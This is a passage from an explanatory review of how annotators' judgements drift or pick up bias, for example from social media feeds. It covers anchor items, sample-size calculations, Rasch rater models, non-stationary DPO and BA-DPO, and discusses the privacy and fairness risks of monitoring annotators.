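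Filtering out the less consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Adding the 11 prompts from the other comparison gives 28, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure. The paper does not show its calculation, but that figure may combine the effect of removing inconsistent annotators with the effect of removing consistent ones.

It is also doubtful that the filter removed the right people. Each annotator rated each prompt only once, so the researchers couldn't check whether anyone gave the same answer twice. Instead, they measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The dataset deliberately includes both mild and dangerous requests. Someone who carefully distinguished between them within a theme could therefore count as inconsistent,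 while someone who rated the whole theme as harmful would count as consistent.

This may help explain why the "consistent" half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take the difference as evidence that unstable annotators are more permissive, but people who judge each request separately might also give more low ratings. Filtering clearly changes the verdict on some prompts, but it is unknown whether it makes the verdicts more accurate, and the researchers say they have not established that it would improve a reward model.

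### Social media use and stable opinions

The kidney study did not record participants' social media use, so it gives a baseline for instability but cannot show what caused it. Ghafouri and colleagues included self-reported social media use in their analysis of PluriHarms, along with age, politics and other characteristics. They found no link between social media use and inconsistency (coefficient −0.006, standard error 0.016). This is weak evidence either way, because the analysis covered only 97 people and used the same questionable measure of inconsistency.

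Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), who introduced the dataset in *PluriHarms*, found that more frequent users of social media gave higher harm ratings. This is one of the few direct comparisons between social media use and judgements about AI, but it shows only a correlation. Annotators' characteristics together explained about 2% of the variation in ratings. The analysis accounted for differences between prompts but apparently not for similarities among one person's 150 ratings, so it probably overstates how certain the link is.

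Social media could bias annotators without making them inconsistent. Someone who absorbed an opinion from it years ago may give the same answer every time, and would then pass the tests that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for a genuine preference. If developers gave consistent annotators more weight, as the paper suggests they could, they might increase the influence of the opinions that social media had instilled most firmly. Stability checks are better for finding careless or undecided annotators than for finding where anyone's opinions came from.

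### Reflection, fatigue and the feed

Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow some changes in people's judgements and ignore others. They call a change legitimate if it comes from reflection, new information or new values, and arbitrary if it comes from something like tiredness, wandering attention or a cognitive bias. Developers might give recent answers more weight when changes are legitimate, and use training methods that tolerate noise when changes are arbitrary.

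Choices alone often can't show which kind of change has happened. The participants who came to rely on one fact may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons. That would help, but people don't always know them. Participants with stable answers seemed to base their choices on few facts, yet said that more had been important. Rehren also found, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, that changes in moral judgement were hard to explain as people changing their minds.

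Social media may change a person's views in legitimate or arbitrary ways. The change is arbitrary if someone believes a false claim more because they have seen it before, since repetition is not evidence. If a reader stops using a word because a post explained why it insults disabled people, the change is legitimate, even though an algorithm chose the post. Many cases are mixed, because the arguments that persuade someone may be sound but one-sided, whether they found those arguments while posting for likes or saw them in a feed that selects for engagement.

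One possible test is whether a person would keep the opinion after learning how they came to hold it and hearing the best case against it. This could work for opinions that rest on likes or repetition. It is less reliable for someone who has used a feed for years, because the feed may also have changed the standards they use to judge the arguments. Bob, who comes to believe conspiracy theories in the example by Carroll and colleagues, might well approve of how he was persuaded.

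Annotators' judgments can also shift together because many of them learn something true online at the same time. If they discover from social media that a common piece of medical advice is dangerous, they will start to mark down AI answers that repeat it, and a reward model should learn this correlated shift. A developer who treated the shift as bias and went back to the old labels, which also reflected outside influences, would be training the model to give dangerous advice.

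But if developers accept every change in annotators' judgements, they let platforms' ranking systems influence how chatbots behave, even for people who have never used those platforms. Developers can detect such changes by giving annotators the same comparisons, called anchor items, at intervals, but they still have to decide whether to change the model to match.

Clinical evidence can settle the question about medical advice, but not how much offence a joke should be allowed to cause or how firmly a chatbot should challenge a user's politics. A developer who calls the new view on those questions biased is choosing the old view, and should explain why the old view is better.

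## Detecting and correcting a shift in annotators' views

An anchor item is a fixed pair of answers that annotators judge more than once. If one answer starts to win more often, the cause must be the annotators or the conditions they work in. Ordinary annotation tasks can't isolate this cause, because the models that write the answers also change.

Few developers could check their existing data this way. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and time records needed to measure how stable people's preferences are. A developer therefore has to plan for anchors before any shift happens.

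### How many judgements an anchor needs

Suppose annotators used to choose one of an anchor's two answers 50% of the time and now choose it 53.7% of the time, as in the first worked example. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, each wave of judgements needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Here n is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.249) / 0.037², or about 2,900 judgements per wave. Detecting the shift to 51.8% in the rough estimate from feed to label would take about 12,100 judgements per wave.

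These judgements must be independent, but several judgements from one person are not independent of each other. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgements, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If each annotator supplies 20 judgements that correlate at 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each wave needs about 8,400 judgements from 420 people.

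Surveying the same people in both waves can reduce the number of people needed, because most of the differences between people cancel out. If 20% of them change their answer and the net shift is still 3.7 points, about 1,150 people answering once in each wave would be enough.

Small checks can easily miss drift. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled material from research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second. On the repeats, that annotator changed only two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which could be chance (p = 0.5). Eighty repeats were too few to show whether the annotator's standard had changed or the second batch contained more annoying material.

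Checking too often can cause false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used anchors with fixed human labels to monitor AI judges. A standard test, repeated after every new score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that something has changed, and it raises an alarm if a starting stake of 1 grows to 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. Monitoring several criteria requires a higher threshold. When a different model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. Li did not test it on people, whose views would probably change more gradually.

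Anchors should also appear at random points in a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images and finds that some workers' accuracy changed considerably as they worked. If anchors always came at the end, the effect of a longer working day could be mistaken for a change of opinion.

### Keeping anchors fresh

Li's method relies on anchor scores changing only when the judge changes. With people, the anchors themselves can change the judge. Annotators may remember their previous answer, or find a false claim more believable because they have read it twice.

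One solution is to divide the anchors at random into two sets, A and B. One group of annotators judges set A in the first wave and set B in the second, and another group of equal size does the reverse. Every comparison then appears in both waves, but neither group sees it twice. A third group judges set A both times. If only this group shifts, repetition is the likely cause, but if all three shift, something else has probably changed.

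An anchor can also go out of date. A joke about a politician may read differently after a scandal, even to someone whose politics haven't changed. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes a similar problem in education, where test questions can become easier or harder as teaching changes or the questions become familiar. Developers therefore need many anchors on each subject, so that one news story cannot determine the result.

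### Rater drift in educational testing

Examiners have dealt with this problem for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests pupils across the United States, has current raters rescore answers from earlier years. *NAEP's t statistics* describes how supervisors then test whether the scores have changed. For questions worth two or three points, NAEP also expects agreement between old and new scores to stay within 8 percent of the earlier agreement between raters. Agreement alone would be a poor check for bias in AI feedback, because a small shift in one direction could stay within that limit.

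Whether rescoring detects drift also depends on the analysis. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) found that the usual analysis of rescored answers was ineffective, but that one accounting for the design of the rescoring had good power to detect drift.

The many-facet Rasch model separates the quality of an answer from the habits of the person scoring it. For a rating scale, it can be written as

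ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. θ is the quality of the answer, δ is the difficulty of the criterion (such as factual accuracy), α is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching score k.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a version of this model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries by 15 people who had helped OpenAI compare summarisation systems. A system based on the language model T5 had the highest raw average among the AI systems, but two systems trained with human feedback scored higher after the researchers adjusted for rater effects. The new ranking is uncertain because they fitted a separate model for each system, and those models may not share a scale.

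Analysts detect drift by letting a rater's severity change over time in the model. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* gives each rater a severity for each period and assumes it usually stays close to its value in the previous period. Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0.2, τₖ is 0 and a rater's severity rises from 0.3 to 0.45. The log-odds of the rater giving the higher of two adjacent scores rather than the lower fall from 0.5 to 0.35, which lowers the probability from 62.2% to 58.7%.

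The model can detect a shift in annotators' views only if some answers, called anchors, are rated in both periods. If every answer in the second period were new, lower scores could equally well mean harsher raters or worse answers. Because an anchor's quality stays the same, a change in its score indicates a change in the raters.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show how to place new raters on an existing scale. They started with a hate-speech scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. They kept the comments' scores and the questions' difficulty fixed at the values from those ratings, and estimated how severely nine AI models rated the comments compared with those people. A developer could use the same method to place this year's annotators on last year's scale.

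General severity cancels out in comparisons, so the developer needs to know whether annotators have become harsher towards one kind of answer. Sachdeva and Boudol similarly tested whether AI models' severity depended on which social group a comment was about. An equivalent test for a feed's influence would include an extra term for each combination of period and political slant.

### Tracing the cause

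Even perfect anchors can only measure change since the first wave, so they miss any influence from before annotators were hired. They also can't identify the cause of a change, because new guidelines, tiredness, better chatbots and world events could all produce the same shift.

The easiest way to look for a cause is to record annotators' media use and compare it with their judgements. A developer could ask which platforms and feeds they use, and for how long. But annotators may misremember, and those who already hold an opinion may choose platforms where it is popular. Evidence that the same person's judgements changed after their media use did would be more convincing, though a third factor, such as an election, could still explain both changes.

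Comparing annotator pools with different exposure gives stronger evidence if a platform changes its ranking in one country before another. Suppose the affected pool's preference for some kind of answer rises from 50% to 54%, while the other pool's rises from 50% to 51.5%. The 2.5-point difference is an estimate of the ranking change's effect. This assumes that the two pools would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the annotators live through different elections or work for different contractors.

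Only random assignment removes these differences between people. Researchers could turn on an algorithmic feed for a random half of consenting annotators who don't yet use one. All the annotators would privately judge the same balanced sets of anchors before the feed is turned on and about two months after. A final round some months later would show whether any effect lasted.

An experiment to detect such a shift would have to be large. If the feed moved preferences from 50% to 51.8%, and each person judged 50 comparisons with a correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements, each group would need about 1,400 people. Asking each person for more judgements would help only a little, because each group would still need at least about 1,200. The experiment on X had only 1,206 people in total in the two groups that began on the chronological feed. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers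 would reduce the number needed, but a correlation above 0.1 would increase it.

Participants should know in advance that the feed might bias them, and be free to leave without losing pay or other work. Their judgements should also stay out of training data.

### An audit designed for stress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of finished chatbots, based on their hypothesis that distressed annotators favour emotional validation. An auditor would give each chatbot 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and requests on the border between emotional support and safety refusal. The auditor would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how soon it suggests practical help.

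If the hypothesis is right, the effect should be strongest on prompts about distress and nearly absent on neutral ones. A similar increase in warmth on all prompts would point to another cause. Likewise, if a social media feed had promoted one side of a dispute about immigration, it should affect annotators' judgements about immigration but not about recipes.

The researchers plan to test their measurements on three versions of Tulu 3, a public chatbot, saved at successive stages of its training, but they have not reported results. Even a positive result would show only that the audit can detect differences in emotional style, not that distressed annotators caused them, because the data and methods also changed between stages.

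Their advice on data applies here better than the list of emotional features. They suggest checking whether labels drift with time and topic, and whether sudden changes coincide with new guidelines or models. If the drift disappears after accounting for these, the hypothesis is weaker. They also point out that developers often test a reward model on unseen preferences from the same annotators. If those annotators share a bias, a reward model with the same bias will pass the test.

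Annotators' exposure to social media is harder to measure than their exposure to stressful work. An employer can use the tasks it assigned to estimate how much distressing material annotators have handled, but it has no record of what they read at home.

### Giving older labels less weight

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) introduces non-stationary DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation that handles changing preferences by giving older labels less weight. A label from time t has the weight γ^(T − t − 1), where T is the present and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a label loses 5% of its weight at each step. Over 100 steps with equal amounts of data, the latest 20 receive about 65% of the total weight.

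The researchers tested the method on Llama-2-7b-chat, using three datasets with simulated shifts. In one, survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final opinions more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary methods. In the other two, one automatic scoring system replaced another as the source of the labels, either suddenly or gradually. The advantage reached 20 percentage points when most preferences changed shortly before the end. When nothing changed, the method did as well as ordinary DPO.

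This is good evidence that the method follows a shift, but the researchers treated the latest preferences as the correct ones. The plain-language summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives the example of asking how good language models are at mathematics, which should get different answers in 2020 and 2025. In that case, the newer labels are better because the facts have changed.

If the change is a bias, giving recent labels more weight makes the model learn more of it. Suppose annotators are evenly split between two equally good answers for 80 steps, and then a feed leads them to choose one answer 53.7% of the time for the last 20. With equal weights, that answer's average is 50.7%, and the model learns a bonus of about 0.03 for it. With γ at 0.95, the average is 52.4% and the bonus is about 0.10, more than three times as large. The method would help if the older labels were the biased ones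 and annotators had since recovered.

Reversing the weights would preserve old mistakes, so a developer has to know whether a change in annotators' views is an improvement before deciding how to weight it.

### Subtracting a declared bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, take a different approach. A developer names a feature that should not affect the result, such as length or a political phrase, and the method estimates how much annotators favour it. For annotator k, the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B are

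r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × (f(A) − f(B))

Here r is the reward for an answer, f is 1 if the answer has the declared feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is the annotator's bias towards that feature. Training attributes part of the annotator's choice to this bias, so the chatbot doesn't have to learn that part as quality.

But votes cannot show how much of a shared preference is bias. Suppose two annotators have biases of 0.5 and 0.1 towards a feature that deserves no reward. Their votes would be no different if their biases were 0.4 and 0 and the feature deserved a reward of 0.1. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, if annotators' comparisons overlap enough, the differences between their biases can be determined from votes, but the average cannot. By default, the method is designed to keep the feature as common as it was in the starting model. The developer can instead set a target, such as half of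 all answers.

Tests of this method used 60 simulated annotators and answers signed with first names associated with women or men and with Black or white people. The tests also used MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, who tended to prefer longer answers. The table covers the version of the method that estimates one bias for the whole pool of annotators.

| Measure and model | Before preference training | After ordinary DPO | After BA-DPO |
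|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a woman's name, Qwen 0.5B | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| Chance of a woman's name, Llama 8B | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Chance of a Black-associated name, Qwen 0.5B | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Chance of a Black-associated name, Llama 8B | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |
| Average length in tokens, Qwen 0.5B | 289 | 385 | 341 |
| Average length in tokens, Llama 8B | 310 | 378 | 344 |

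The method removed most of the planted bias involving names and about half of the extra length. The results for names are easier to interpret because the researchers knew that the names had nothing to do with quality. A longer answer is sometimes better, so removing all the extra length might have made the chatbot worse. The researchers did not test political opinions or any change over time.

Anchors could extend the method to changes in an annotator's views over time. A developer could treat the same annotator in January and June as two annotators, and use comparisons judged in both months to determine how much that person's bias had changed. Subtracting the change would return the bias to its January level, which treats January's opinions as the standard. This follows from the proof if the feature's real value has stayed the same, but nobody appears to have tried it.

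Software must be able to recognise the declared feature, and the method leaves any undeclared bias in place. A developer who declared partisan slogans as a bias might miss a feed's effect on which facts annotators consider important. Developers could also misuse the method by declaring an opinion they dislike as a bias.

### Recruitment, accuracy prompts and outcomes

Developers can balance the pool of annotators before collecting any labels. Balancing by party can miss a feed's influence, so they would need to balance by media use as well. Suppose heavy users of a feed choose a certain kind of answer 53.7% of the time and everyone else chooses it 50% of the time. Reducing heavy users from 70% of the pool to 40% would lower the overall figure from 52.6% to 51.5%. This would reduce the bias but not remove it, and only if media use caused the difference. A pool that matched the public would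 still include the feed's influence on the public.

Asking annotators whether a claim is accurate before they choose an answer takes little effort, and similar prompts helped content moderators. But nobody has tested whether this improves preference data, and it does not correct shifts in annotators' views on tone or values.

Outcomes can supply information that votes can't. If two kinds of medical answer lead patients to seek suitable care equally often, but annotators prefer one kind by 0.15 on the log-odds scale, the developer has reason to treat that preference as bias for this purpose. BA-DPO could then use the result to set the average that votes don't determine. A developer can also compare predictions with later events, or run the code that annotators preferred.

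An outcome used as a check has to be independent of approval, so whether users return to a chatbot is a poor check on flattery. For offence and political neutrality, there may be no suitable outcome.

### Privacy, political screening and minority views

Records of what annotators read can reveal their politics, religion or health, and estimates of their bias may do the same. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating annotators' identifiers and estimates of their individual bias as personal data. They also found that estimating one bias for the whole pool produced nearly the same chatbot as estimating one for each person, which suggests that a developer could correct a known bias without profiling individuals. Individual records are still useful for measuring drift, but a separate research team could hold them and report only group averages to managers.

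Annotators who depend on the company for work may not be able to consent freely, since they may agree to share their browsing history for fear of losing assignments. Monitoring could also distort the judgements it is meant to protect, because annotators who think their employer is looking for political bias might start choosing whatever looks neutral to a manager.

Using this information to select workers would be political screening. An employer could reject applicants who use a certain platform, or stop giving work to people whose opinions have changed. Even if the employer wanted a balanced pool, individuals would lose income because of their lawful opinions. Weighting groups' answers after collection avoids some of this harm, but the employer still has to know or estimate which group each person belongs to.

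Methods from educational testing can make the problem worse when a question has no correct answer. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes mixing in answers that experts have already scored, then retraining or dismissing raters who disagree too often. That is reasonable for a mathematics exam with a clear marking scheme, but on a disputed political question it would enforce the experts' opinion.

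Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging raters in the lowest and highest 2.5% on measures such as severity for further training. This rule would flag about 50 people in a pool of 1,000 on each measure, however well everyone worked. It could also flag the wrong people if many annotators shifted in the same direction. If a feed made 95% of annotators more lenient towards an insult, the remaining 5% would look unusually severe, even though they were the only ones who hadn't changed.

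If developers remove annotators for disagreeing with the majority about whether a remark is insulting, they might lose people who belong to the group it targets and understand it better than everyone else. They can reduce this risk by removing annotators only for failures that don't depend on opinion, such as choosing an answer that is plainly irrelevant to the prompt. They can then report how often a minority's judgements differ from the majority's, and ask people on both sides for their reasons before deciding which judgements to train on.
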